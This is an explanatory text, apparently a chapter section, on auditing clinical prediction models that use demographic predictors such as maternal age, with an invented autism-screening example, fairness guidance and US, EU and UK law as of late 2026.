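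In *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry*, Doukas, Galanis and colleagues (2026) conclude that a prediction can reduce stigma as well as increase it, depending on how clinicians frame the result and whether they can offer useful help. Some patients feel less to blame after a biological explanation, while others come to see their condition as permanent. Only 8 of the 62 publications reviewed were original empirical studies, so this conclusion rests more on argument than on measurement. It fits the evidence on the age-35 label, which came with extra care, and on the German help-seekers, some of whom wanted a prediction only if doctors could treat the disease.

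## How to test a model that uses demographic predictors

Before any family sees a score, developers can check a demographic predictor for most of the problems described so far. The table lists eight steps in the order developers would take them. The first six need little more than the developers' own records, while the last two need specialists and families.

| Step | What it can catch |
|---|---|
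| 1. Write down why the model uses the predictor | A predictor that nobody has a reason for, or that stands in for something easy to record |
| 2. Retrain the model without it | A predictor that adds nothing to the other inputs |
| 3. Check calibration and errors within groups and their intersections | Predictions that are right on average but wrong for one group |
| 4. Compute the PPV at the local base rate | A high PPV that comes from the make-up of the study sample |
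| 5. Measure net benefit | Extra accuracy that changes few decisions, or worsens them |
| 6. Predict the sensitive attribute from the other inputs | An attribute whose information stays in the model after its removal |
| 7. Check the outcome label by direct assessment | A link with diagnosis but not with the disease |
| 8. Ask the people whom the score describes | Wording that misleads or shames, or that keeps families away |

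Suppose a clinic screens 100,000 children for autism at 18 months. Its model uses the child's speech, gestures and play, and whether the mother was 40 or over at the birth. The clinic refers every child with a predicted risk of 5% or more to a specialist. Of the 5,000 children whose mothers were that old, 150 (3%) later get an autism diagnosis, compared with 1,900 (2%) of the other 95,000. The figures are invented, but the gap between the groups is close to the Danish one, and the model's AUC is 0.86, like that of the Israeli model.

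### A reason that could turn out to be wrong

*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) asks developers who consider race as a predictor to explain their reasoning, including the potential harms and benefits. It makes sense to ask the same about the mother's age. The reason is most useful if a later test could refute it. For example, a developer might say that autism is more common among children of older mothers, even when specialists assess every child. If that is false, step 7 would show it. It is less useful to say that children of older mothers get more autism diagnoses, because that is true of the records whatever the cause.

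### Retraining without the mother's age

The developers next train a second model on the same children, leaving out the mother's age. They should not just delete her age from the finished model, because the weights on its other predictors were fitted with her age included.

In this example the AUC is 0.86 with or without the mother's age. Only 7% of the autistic children and 5% of the others have a mother of 40 or over, so including her age rarely changes which of two children the model ranks higher. A developer who looked only at the AUC would drop the mother's age from the model.

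The calibration check gives a different answer. Among the children of older mothers, 150 diagnoses occur. The model with the mother's age predicts 150, and the model without it predicts about 105. Chance could move a count of 150 by about 24 in either direction (twice its square root), so the second model's gap of 45 is a real error.

### Small groups and unequal error rates

The same check is much weaker for combinations of groups, because each contains fewer children. If 22% of the autistic children are girls, about 33 of the 150 are daughters of older mothers, and the model without the mother's age predicts about 23. Chance could move a count of 33 by about 11, so the developers could not distinguish this error from chance, although it is proportionally as large as before. Two age groups, two sexes, five ethnic groups and three income bands make 60 combinations, with an average of 34 autistic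 children in each. Even a perfect model would fail a test at the usual 5% level in about three of them. Developers can report the uncertainty for each small group and pool records from several clinics, but a lack of significant errors would not prove that the model works for everyone.

Developers also have to decide which differences between groups count as errors. Ladin and colleagues simulated 2 million patients in two groups and tested the very formula that had generated the data, so the model could not be wrong about either group. With a threshold of 10%, the results were:

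| | Group with fewer cases | Group with more cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| AUC | 0.683 | 0.684 |
| Average calibration error | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sensitivity | 42% | 78% |
| Specificity | 81% | 46% |
| PPV | 14% | 18% |
| Net benefit | 0.01 | 0.05 |

An auditor who compared only sensitivity and specificity would have reported a serious fault in a flawless model. Ladin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing groups by calibration and AUC, which do not depend directly on how common the outcome is. Net benefit does, so it is useful for comparing two models in the same group but not for comparing one model's performance across groups.

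### The base rate where the clinic works

The screener's sensitivity is 56% and its specificity 92%. Its PPV is 12% among the clinic's 100,000 children, but the developers would have reported about 87% if they had tested it on a sample in which half the children were autistic.

A balanced sample also distorts the probabilities. If the developers had trained the model on that sample, an output of 50% would correspond to a risk of about 2% in the clinic, and a patient at the 5% threshold would get an output of 72%. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of prediction studies, includes questions for reviewers on whether developers who rebalanced the data corrected the probabilities afterwards, and whether they tested the model on data they had not rebalanced.

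### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit combines the affected people a model finds and the false alarms it raises into one number. For a threshold t and n people screened,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

TP (true positives) is the number of affected people the model flags, and FP (false positives) is the number of unaffected people it flags. The threshold t sets the weight, t/(1 − t). At a 5% threshold, a needless referral counts 1/19 as much as finding an affected child, the same ratio as in the colorectal cancer study.

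| Threshold of 5%, per 100,000 children | Without the mother's age | With the mother's age |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children flagged | 1,143 | 1,158 |
| Other children flagged | 8,150 | 8,391 |
| Net benefit, in autistic children found | 1,143 − 8,150/19 = 714 | 1,158 − 8,391/19 = 716 |

Using the mother's age finds 15 more autistic children but produces 241 more false alarms. After weighing the false alarms against this benefit, the net gain is equivalent to finding about two more autistic children. All the extra flags fall on children of older mothers, raising the share of those children who are flagged from 10% to 15%.

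A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because clinicians and families disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable. It also shows two policies that need no model: referring nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and referring everybody, which is worthwhile only at very low thresholds.

| Threshold | Refer everybody | Model without the mother's age | Model with the mother's age |
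|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51 | 1,149 | 1,151 |
| 5% | −3,105 | 714 | 716 |
| 10% | −8,833 | 416 | 419 |

Both versions are far better than no model at every threshold. If the recorded diagnoses are right, including the mother's age adds two or three children per 100,000, a small gain like the one from including race in diabetes screening.

### Looking for proxies

If the developers drop the mother's age, they should check whether the other inputs still reveal it. They can train another model to predict, from the child's speech, gestures and play, whether the mother was 40 or over. An AUC near 0.5 would mean that these inputs don't reveal her age. If the screener also used caesarean delivery and the number of older siblings, the AUC might be 0.75, and dropping her age would remove only part of the information about it. The developers can repeat the test after shuffling the mothers' ages among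 the children to see how far chance alone can move the AUC.

A high AUC shows what information the inputs contain, but not how the screener uses it. The developers should also compare the screener's scores for unaffected children of older and younger mothers. If the version without the mother's age still scores the older mothers' children higher, it is using other inputs as a substitute for age. That could be harmless if those children were born early and early birth really raises the risk, so someone has to check which input is responsible.

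The developers can also use the audit to find out what the mother's age stands for. They can predict low family income from the inputs with and without her age. If the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.66 when they include it, her age gives the model information about income that the other inputs lack. They can then add income, or the father's age, to the screener and see whether the mother's age still improves its predictions. In the Danish data, the father's age accounted for only part of the association. If income or education accounted for the rest, the clinic would have no reason to use the mother's age.

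These audits also depend on accurate records of the sensitive attribute. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that American administrative databases misrecord race and ethnicity more often for patients who are not White. If many entries are wrong, an audit will make proxies look weaker than they are.

### Checking the label, and when to drop the mother's age

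Ladin and colleagues offer a quick way to check for label bias without new data, by asking which way the bias would probably run. Missed diagnoses usually make a disease look rarer in disadvantaged groups, so they can't easily explain why Black and Asian Americans have more recorded diabetes than White Americans. The same reasoning counts against using the mother's age in an autism model. Older mothers may find it easier to get a diagnosis for their children, which would make autism look more common among those children, as it does in the records.

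Only direct assessment can then answer the question. If specialists assessed 1,000 children from each group, they would expect to find about 30 cases among the children of older mothers and 20 among the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 5,000 from each group, they would expect 150 and 100, which chance would rarely produce. In this example, 5,000 is every child of an older mother, but examining only a sample of the unflagged children, as described earlier, would take far fewer appointments. The specialists should not know the mother's age, because if they regard it as a risk factor, they may diagnose autism more readily in an older mother's child, and the new label would have the same fault as the old one.

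Suppose the specialists find that 3% of the children in both groups are autistic, and that the records had missed a third of the cases among younger mothers' children. A predicted risk of 5% for a younger mother's child would then mean a true risk of about 7.5%. Two children with the same speech and play would have the same risk, but the clinic might refer only the one with the older mother. This result would justify dropping the mother's age from the model. The clinic would also have to raise the predicted risks of the younger mothers' children, because dropping age would not restore the missing cases.

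If the specialists instead confirm rates of 3% and 2%, the case for keeping the mother's age in the model is that it would help identify about two more autistic children per 100,000. The clinic might still reasonably drop it if using it would lead some families to avoid the check.

### Asking the people whom the score describes

Ladin and colleagues recommend that clinicians tell patients when a model uses race, and suggest an explanation that lists age, sex and race alongside the clinical information. For the autism screener, a nurse might say, "This result is based on what your child did today and on your age when he was born." The clinic should test this sentence with older and younger parents, autistic adults, and families who have stopped coming to appointments. It should find out whether they understand that about seven in eight flagged children are not autistic, whether they would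 accept a referral, and whom they would tell.

Their answers could outweigh the accuracy results. The screener that uses the mother's age finds 1,158 autistic children. If mentioning her age put off one in 500 of their families, the clinic would lose about two of these children, as many as it had gained by using her age. The clinic could avoid this loss by leaving her age out of the explanation, but it would then be hiding something parents might object to.

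Developers often treat patient and public involvement as optional. When Collins and colleagues drew up the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, 69% of the experts they surveyed wanted an item on it, just short of the 70% needed. The organisers kept the item for further discussion, and it is now item 19. Developers can satisfy it by describing how patients took part or by stating that none did.

### What the published guidance covers

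GUIDE gives the most detailed guidance on when a sensitive predictor belongs in a model. A panel of 14 experts developed it over five rounds of voting between 2020 and 2021, keeping only items that at least 75% of them agreed with. Its 31 items cover only race and ethnicity in the United States, so they apply to parental age only by analogy. The panel allows race in a model that informs a patient's own decision only if its effect is statistically robust, independent of other facts that clinicians could collect, and large enough to change some decisions. For models that ration care, the panel says the main consideration should be whether including race reduces disparities.

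TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items on what a published study should report. A dozen of these items or their parts address fairness, including known health inequalities, whether clinicians assessed the outcome in the same way in every group, and performance in key subgroups. Collins and colleagues state that the guideline does not prescribe how to build or evaluate a model. A study could therefore follow it completely and still describe an unfair model.

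PROBAST+AI has 34 questions, 16 on how developers built a model and 18 on how they tested it. Moons and colleagues ask whether developers measured calibration, discrimination (which the AUC measures) and net benefit. None of the questions mentions sensitive attributes or the reason for including a predictor, although Moons and colleagues discuss fairness in their explanations. The mother's age would easily pass the questions about predictors, because clinics record it the same way for everyone and have it when they run the model. The question most likely to cause trouble is whether clinicians diagnosed the outcome without knowing the predictors.

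STANDING Together makes recommendations about the data that developers start from. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and 194 of them voted on 32 draft items, according to EASE's *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2025). HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025) reports 29 final recommendations, 18 of which advise the people who compile datasets on documentation. The documentation should describe who is in the data and what its limitations are, and include a summary in plain language. Such documentation would have warned users of the Israeli well-baby records about the missing fathers' ages and the many missing diagnoses.

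In 2023, Corinne Evans, Eric Johnson and Jennifer Lin published a methods report on bias in prediction models, commissioned by the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends screening and other preventive care. Like GUIDE, the report builds on Paulus and Kent's distinction between polar and non-polar decisions. All three later worked with Siddique and colleagues on *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, which provides ten questions on racial and ethnic equity to add to existing appraisal tools. These questions could fill the gap in PROBAST+AI for race, but nobody has yet tested how consistently different reviewers answer them.

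*Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* lists "points to consider" for six stages, from a model's purpose to its deployment. At the first stage, developers should ask what race represents in the model and whether the affected groups need the model. They should also ask whether facts such as income, education and language could supplement or replace race. In one study it cites, predictions of hospital deaths improved for Black patients after the researchers added such facts.

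### Where the guidance conflicts

Experts disagree about whether developers must understand why a predictor works. In GUIDE, Ladin and colleagues say that a valid prediction needs only associations that stay stable in similar populations. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* is stricter and recommends that developers include race only when it can make the model fairer and they clearly understand its role and meaning. If we apply these standards for understanding to the mother's age, its use in Down syndrome screening would meet both. Its use in the autism screener might meet GUIDE's standard once the developers had adjusted for the father's age, but it would fail the stricter one because nobody can yet explain most of the association.

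The stricter rule seems better for autism and the looser one for diabetes. A blood test can show that the excess risk of diabetes is real, even if its causes are unknown. Autism has no such test, so an explanation of why older mothers' children are diagnosed more often would be one of the few protections against a misleading label. A clinic that had assessed enough children directly would need that explanation less.

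Experts also disagree about what counts as a fairness test. Ladin and colleagues put calibration first, and their simulation shows why equal error rates can be the wrong target. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, argue that good calibration and discrimination do not guarantee fairness, because combined data can hide inequalities. They want developers to choose measures that suit the decision, such as equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates. Their review could therefore count a developer who followed GUIDE closely as having done no fairness test.

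GUIDE sets no threshold at which the benefit of using race outweighs the harms, and leaves that decision to judgement. Its panel considered the benefit of better predictions and three possible harms: treating people according to their group, encouraging the belief that races differ biologically, and damaging patients' trust. It also accepted that using race often brings only a modest clinical gain, so a model without race may often be preferable even where race improves accuracy.

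### How often developers run these tests

Rountree and colleagues searched Google Scholar in November 2023 for widely cited models in leading journals. They found 23 papers on cardiovascular disease, published since 2013, and 22 on COVID-19, published since 2021. None of the 45 papers used a fairness metric.

| | Cardiovascular disease | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 23 | 22 |
| Used a fairness metric | 0 | 0 |
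| Checked accuracy or calibration across subgroups | 7 | 9 |
| Built separate models for each sex | 6 | 2 |
| Built separate models by race or ethnicity | 0 | 0 |
| Had data on race or ethnicity | 14 | 10 |
| Of those, more than half the people from one group | 13 | 5 |

The subgroup counts come from an earlier version of the review, a preprint by Rountree and colleagues. Of the 45 papers, 16 ran at least part of step 3, so developers did more testing than the zeros imply. Ladin and colleagues consider calibration within groups the more important test, and by that standard the share of developers who did something useful is closer to a third than to none. That is still low, and these models were among the most influential in their fields.

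Even developers who want to test a model across groups often lack the data. One of the COVID-19 studies had over 9 million patient records, but more than 85% of the patients were White or had no recorded ethnicity. Of the 24 papers with data on race or ethnicity, 6 stated that patients had reported it themselves and 2 used genetic ancestry. The other 16 did not explain how they measured it, so readers could not tell what a difference between groups meant.

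The review covers only two diseases and relies on highly cited papers, which tend to be older. The TRIPOD+AI guidance appeared in April 2024, after the review's search, so the counts cannot show whether it has changed anything. In January 2025 the researchers searched PubMed and found five papers that made fairness metrics a core part of testing a new model, including models for postpartum depression and pre-eclampsia. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system that reviewers could use to measure how completely later studies report such tests. Neither the review nor the scoring system covers parental age.

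### Measuring stigma

GUIDE, TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI give developers no way to measure stigma. Ladin and colleagues come closest by listing damage to patients' trust among the harms of using race, but they know of no direct evidence for it. Studies therefore report a predictor's benefits as numbers in the results and mention this harm only in the discussion, if at all.

A break-even calculation can at least show how much harm would cancel the benefit. Using the mother's age in the screener adds 256 flags and a net benefit equal to finding about two more autistic children. If each of those flags caused a family harm equal to just 1% of the benefit of finding an autistic child, beyond the harm that the threshold already assigns to a false alarm, the extra flags would do more harm than good.

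Researchers could measure the harm with existing methods. Yang and colleagues asked people at risk of psychosis matching questions about their label and their symptoms, and a clinic could adapt these for parents by asking separately about the flag and the child's behaviour. The clinic could also choose at random which families hear that the mother's age contributed to the result, then compare shame, secrecy and attendance six months later. This would separate the effect of mentioning her age from the effect of the flag, but the clinic would need ethical approval to withhold the explanation from some families, even briefly.

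The screener's cut-off at 40 would also allow a regression discontinuity study, like the one by Geiger and colleagues on the label at 35. If parents just above the cut-off reported more blame or kept the result more secret than those just below it, the model's use of age would be the likely reason. Few children would have both a mother close to 40 and a score close to 5%, so researchers would need records from many clinics. A clinic that found such an effect could remove the jump by using the mother's exact age, which would also better match the gradual rise in risk.

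## Laws and official rules on demographic predictors in health care

A model can break the law even if it passes every fairness test, and some lawful models fail most of these tests. Discrimination law draws on two ideas that often lead to opposite conclusions about the same predictor.

### Two ideas of discrimination

Under the anti-classification principle, institutions should not treat people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, even with good intentions. Under the anti-subordination principle, they should not keep a disadvantaged group in a worse position, whether or not they look at the trait. American lawyers pursue the first mainly through claims of disparate treatment, and the second through claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more and its user cannot justify it. In the leading disparate impact case, Griggs v. Duke Power (1971),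 the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for jobs that did not need one, a requirement that excluded far more Black than White applicants. European and British lawyers call the two kinds of claim direct and indirect discrimination.

| Model | Anti-classification | Anti-subordination |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes screener that uses race | Objects, because two people of the same age and weight get different advice | Accepts it, because it finds Asian adults whom the race-blind model would miss |
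| Algorithm that ranks patients by expected spending, without race | Accepts it | Objects, because sicker Black patients rank behind healthier White ones |
| Old kidney formula that raised Black patients' estimates | Objects | Objects, because it delayed their transplants |

Under anti-classification, a neutral predictor that acts as a proxy is a problem only if someone chose it because of the protected group. An auditor can therefore check for most violations by reading the list of inputs, but will miss a model that reconstructs race from postcode and insurance type. Anti-subordination also covers that model, but applying it requires evidence of what happens to each group, and that evidence can be mixed. For example, when lung tests are done without a race adjustment, some Black patients get earlier treatment and others lose a job.

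Courts that hear disparate-impact claims usually also ask whether the practice serves a legitimate need and whether a less harmful practice would meet that need equally well. Retraining a model without a predictor helps answer the second question. If including the mother's age does not improve an autism model's predictions, a clinic can hardly argue that it needs her age.

### Section 1557 and decision tools

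The main American rule is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which covers nearly every hospital. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out the details in a 2024 regulation, whose current text is online in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). Section 92.210 deals with "patient care decision support tools" and imposes three duties on hospitals, clinics and insurers:

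- They must not discriminate through such tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify the tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The last two duties began on 1 May 2025. The definition of a tool includes non-automated methods, so it covers a printed table of Down syndrome risk by maternal age as well as a neural network. But it is limited to tools that support clinical decisions, and the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* points out that many tools used in health care fall outside it. Software that only schedules appointments is a likely example.

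Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* lists hospitals, providers and insurers among the covered organisations. A company that only sells software usually receives no federal aid, so the clinic that uses the company's model is responsible for it.

The section does not ban race or age as a predictor. According to the *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*, HHS did not intend to hinder decision tools, which can reduce health disparities. In the preamble to the rule, HHS listed factors it may consider when judging whether a clinic's efforts were reasonable, including the clinic's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the clinic had a process for evaluating tools.

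The duty to identify tools applies to inputs that "measure" a protected trait. Past spending does not measure race, so a hospital would probably not have had to list the algorithm that ranked patients by spending. Only the general ban on discrimination could apply to it.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only so far as they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The following June, HHS (2026) published a notice listing the affected provisions. Section 92.210, which sets the duties on decision tools, is not on the list, and HHS states that the other provisions remain in force, so those duties still apply in December 2026.

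### Disparate impact after 2025

The ban on discriminating "on the basis of race" now covers less than it did in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed the Attorney General to begin repealing the disparate-impact provisions in the regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The order could not change the statute, but agencies can change their own regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) changed its regulations that December, and HHS followed in July 2026 with a rule that took effect immediately.

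According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, HHS removed a provision that barred hospitals from using methods that have the effect of discriminating by race. It also removed one that let hospitals give special consideration to race in order to reach groups their programmes served poorly. Patients cannot sue over discriminatory effects themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that individuals have no right to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI.

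Section 1557's protection against racial discrimination comes from Title VI, and its regulation requires hospitals to follow the Title VI rules. A complaint about a neutral proxy for race will therefore probably now need proof of intent. HHS will still treat statistical disparities as some evidence of intent, but they may not be enough. When the Supreme Court upheld the Massachusetts preference for veterans, it held that foreseeing harm to a group is different from intending it. By that reasoning, a hospital might escape liability even if it kept using a spending algorithm to save money after an audit showed that the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients.

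Attribute-aware models now carry more legal risk. HHS (2026) announced in September that Duke's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions. Admissions are very different from clinical prediction, and the finding does not settle whether a clinical formula may use race, but the same office enforces Section 92.210. A hospital that sets a lower referral threshold for Black patients to make up for missed diagnoses has less legal protection than it had in 2024. Changing the outcome label, as the manufacturer of the spending algorithm did, serves much of the same purpose without classifying patients by race.

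The July 2026 rule changed only Title VI. HHS's regulations under the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 still forbid actions that have the effect of discriminating by age, so HHS can object to an unintended effect on older patients but no longer to the same effect on Black patients. The courts have not settled whether disability law allows claims based on unintended effects. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, describes CVS v. Doe, in which people with HIV argued that an insurance plan harmed them disproportionately by requiring them to use mail-order pharmacies. The parties ended the case in 2021 before the Supreme Court could decide the question.

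### The disclosure rule for clinical software

Clinics need information from developers to find out which tools use race or age. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers to supply it if they want their electronic record software certified. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so most large developers complied.

The rule requires 31 "source attributes" for predictive tools, a list often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), they cover who built and paid for the tool, whom it is meant for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and who maintains it. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks. The regulation, in *Decision support interventions* (2025) from ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification programme, includes separate entries for the use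 of race, ethnicity, language, sex and date of birth. Date of birth most naturally means the patient's own, so a developer could probably have completed that entry for an autism model without mentioning the mother's age.

The rule is about to lose these requirements. In October 2026 ONC finalised HTI-5, a deregulatory package that eliminates the model cards, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The package takes effect on 27 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). As of early December, the disclosure requirements are still law.

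ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and settled on removing 14, but it kept to its plan for model cards. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC's reasons for that plan were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The $1.55 billion in Pennic's title is the estimated saving from the whole package, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost.

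The objection about utility is partly right, because a doctor with ten minutes per patient was never likely to read 31 source attributes. Each customer also decided who could see them, so ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged doctors to ask their managers for access. But the attributes are most relevant to the few people in each hospital who choose tools, and low use by doctors is little evidence of their value to those people. Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that health organisations have asked HHS for more help with governing and evaluating AI tools.

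The repeal leaves Section 92.210 in place, so clinics must still make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use protected traits. From January, however, they will depend on contracts to get the information. A large hospital can refuse to buy a model without a list of its inputs, but a small practice usually uses whatever tools come with its record system.

### The European Union

European law puts more of the burden on developers. The AI Act of 2024 classifies an AI medical device as high-risk if an independent body must certify it. EU device rules require this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a commercial autism model would normally be high-risk. Its developer must manage risks throughout the product's life, examine the training data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and design the system so that a person can oversee and override it.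 The instructions must state how well the system performs for particular groups, where relevant.

Checking a model for ethnic bias requires data on ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process special categories of data, including ethnic origin, health and genetic data, only on limited grounds. Article 10(5) of the AI Act therefore allows developers of high-risk systems to process these categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, pass the data to nobody else, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. This permission does not extend to using ethnicity as a predictor in the finished model, which needs its own legal ground.

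Age is not a special category of data under the GDPR, so comparing a model's errors for children of older and younger mothers requires no special legal ground for using the mother's age. Using the diagnoses in the same file does require one. So does using the model's output, because the GDPR's definition of health data includes disease risk. A healthy baby whom the model flags therefore has health data that an unflagged baby may not have.

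The GDPR also limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. A clinic that refused an autism assessment to every child whose score fell below a threshold could fall under this rule, even if a staff member signed each letter. Human involvement is a weak safeguard in any case. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warns in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that people tend to follow a computer's advice, partly to reduce their own responsibility.

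The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. A month later it proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law instead. Under either date, a developer selling a model in December 2026 has to meet the GDPR and the device rules but not the AI Act's tests for bias.

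### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Equality Act 2010 forbids direct and indirect discrimination based on nine characteristics, including age, race, sex and disability, and applies to health services. Direct discrimination based on race is almost never lawful, but a service may treat people differently by age if it can show that this is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A hospital could defend using maternal age in Down syndrome screening by showing how the risk rises with the mother's age.

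Public bodies must also consider in advance how their policies affect people with different characteristics. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition software without doing enough to check whether it was biased by race or sex. The supplier had treated its training data as a trade secret, but the court did not accept that this excused the police. An NHS hospital that relied on a supplier's assurances when buying a risk model could face the same criticism.

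British data protection law still resembles the GDPR, and it separately permits the processing of ethnicity and health data to monitor equality of opportunity. The medical device regulations date from 2002 and have no specific requirement on demographic bias. They also place much software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products.

### Is parental age covered?

All these laws were written for facts about the person who receives the service. In prenatal screening the mother is the patient, so her age is plainly covered. American regulations under the Age Discrimination Act even contain a test for using age as a proxy. A clinic may use age if

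- age stands in for some other characteristic,
- the programme needs to know that characteristic to operate normally or meet a legal objective,
- age is a reasonable approximation of it, and
- measuring it directly for each person is impractical.

Down syndrome screening passes this test because age stands in for the condition of a woman's eggs, which no clinic can inspect during a pregnancy. An autism model would have difficulty passing because nobody has established which characteristic the mother's age approximates, and some candidates, such as the father's age, would be easy to record.

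It is less clear whether the test applies to the autism model, since its patient is the child. The Section 1557 regulation defines age as how old a person is, and the model uses a parent's age at the child's birth. Two other provisions might still cover it. The duty to identify tools covers inputs that measure age, without specifying whose. Section 92.209 forbids discrimination on the basis of the "respective" traits of a patient and someone with whom the patient has a relationship. A lawyer for the family could argue that the child was refused an assessment because of the mother's age. A lawyer for the clinic could reply that the wording is about pairs of people, such as a couple of different races. The text supports both readings, and the argument appears to be untested. A cautious clinic would include the model in its list of tools.

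The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars health insurers and employers with 15 or more staff from using genetic information against people. It counts diseases in family members as genetic information but excludes "information about the sex or age of any individual". A mother's age is therefore not genetic information under GINA, even where it predicts a chromosomal condition.

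The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) counts a parent's illnesses as genetic information about the child. The parents' prescriptions used in the Israeli model would reveal something about their illnesses, so an American health insurer could not use those records to set a child's premium. If the insurer received only a single score calculated from the prescriptions and the parents' ages, the child's family would have to argue that the score contains the protected information. That argument seems untested. GINA does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance.

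| Law | Mother is the patient (Down syndrome screening) | Child is the patient (autism model) |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 and the Age Discrimination Act (US) | Covers her age; the clinic can justify using it | Unclear; depends on how courts read the rule on association |
| GINA (US) | Excludes her age; covers a fetal DNA result | Excludes the parents' ages; covers their illnesses |
| EU equality directives | Cover age only at work | Cover age only at work |
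| Equality Act (Great Britain) | Covers adults' ages; the clinic can justify using them | Does not protect under-18s from age discrimination in services; a claim based on the mother's age is untested |

Zuiderveen Borgesius foresaw this kind of gap. Most discrimination statutes protect a fixed list of characteristics, and a model can sort people into groups that nobody thought to list, such as children of older mothers. Adding this group to the list would be a poor remedy, since a ban could also block prenatal uses of maternal age that help women. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests considering separate rules for each sector. In medicine, a duty to justify each demographic predictor, whether it describes the patient or someone else, would close most of the gap.

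### Rules inside the hospital

The law is vague or missing on many points, so much depends on what each hospital does. The natural first step is an inventory of every tool that affects care, with its inputs, purpose and owner. American hospitals can hardly meet their duty to identify tools without one. A review committee then decides which tools to allow and when to test them again. The Section 1557 regulation requires organisations with 15 or more employees to appoint a coordinator, accept written grievances and keep the records for three years. A mother who objected to the use of her age could file a grievance.

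Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Local testing can show that a model performs much worse than its developer reported. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on 27,697 patients. The developer had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. There is little evidence on whether hospitals with committees treat patients more fairly than those without.

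Limits on who sees a risk score are hard to enforce. American privacy law restricts sharing for most purposes to the minimum necessary, but exempts sharing between clinicians for treatment, so a hospital has to set its own access controls if it wants only the team that acts on a score to see it. The hospital probably cannot hide the score from the family, because federal rules against information blocking, which HTI-5 left unchanged, generally require hospitals to release electronic records to patients. Parents may therefore read "high risk of autism" in an online portal before anyone has explained it to them.

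Reuse of the score is the greater danger for the child. In the US, health insurers may not charge more for an existing illness, and hospitals may not send records to an employer without the patient's permission. A life insurer, however, can require applicants to let it see their records. The GDPR offers more protection because it generally bars organisations from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Hospitals not covered by the GDPR can write a similar ban into their contracts with developers. They can also delete a score once a specialist has assessed the child, which protects the family even if a contract fails to prevent reuse.

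Critics object that these arrangements are expensive and that nobody knows how much effort is enough. A rural clinic has no statistician, and its manager can hardly tell from the phrase "reasonable efforts" whether one audit a year would do. The National Health Law Program defends the broad wording, arguing that the technology changes quickly and a detailed rule would soon be out of date. HHS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of adequate efforts, and clinics that use the same software could share the cost of testing it. Clinics could start with the tools that ration care or trigger unwanted visits, where a wrong score does the most harm.
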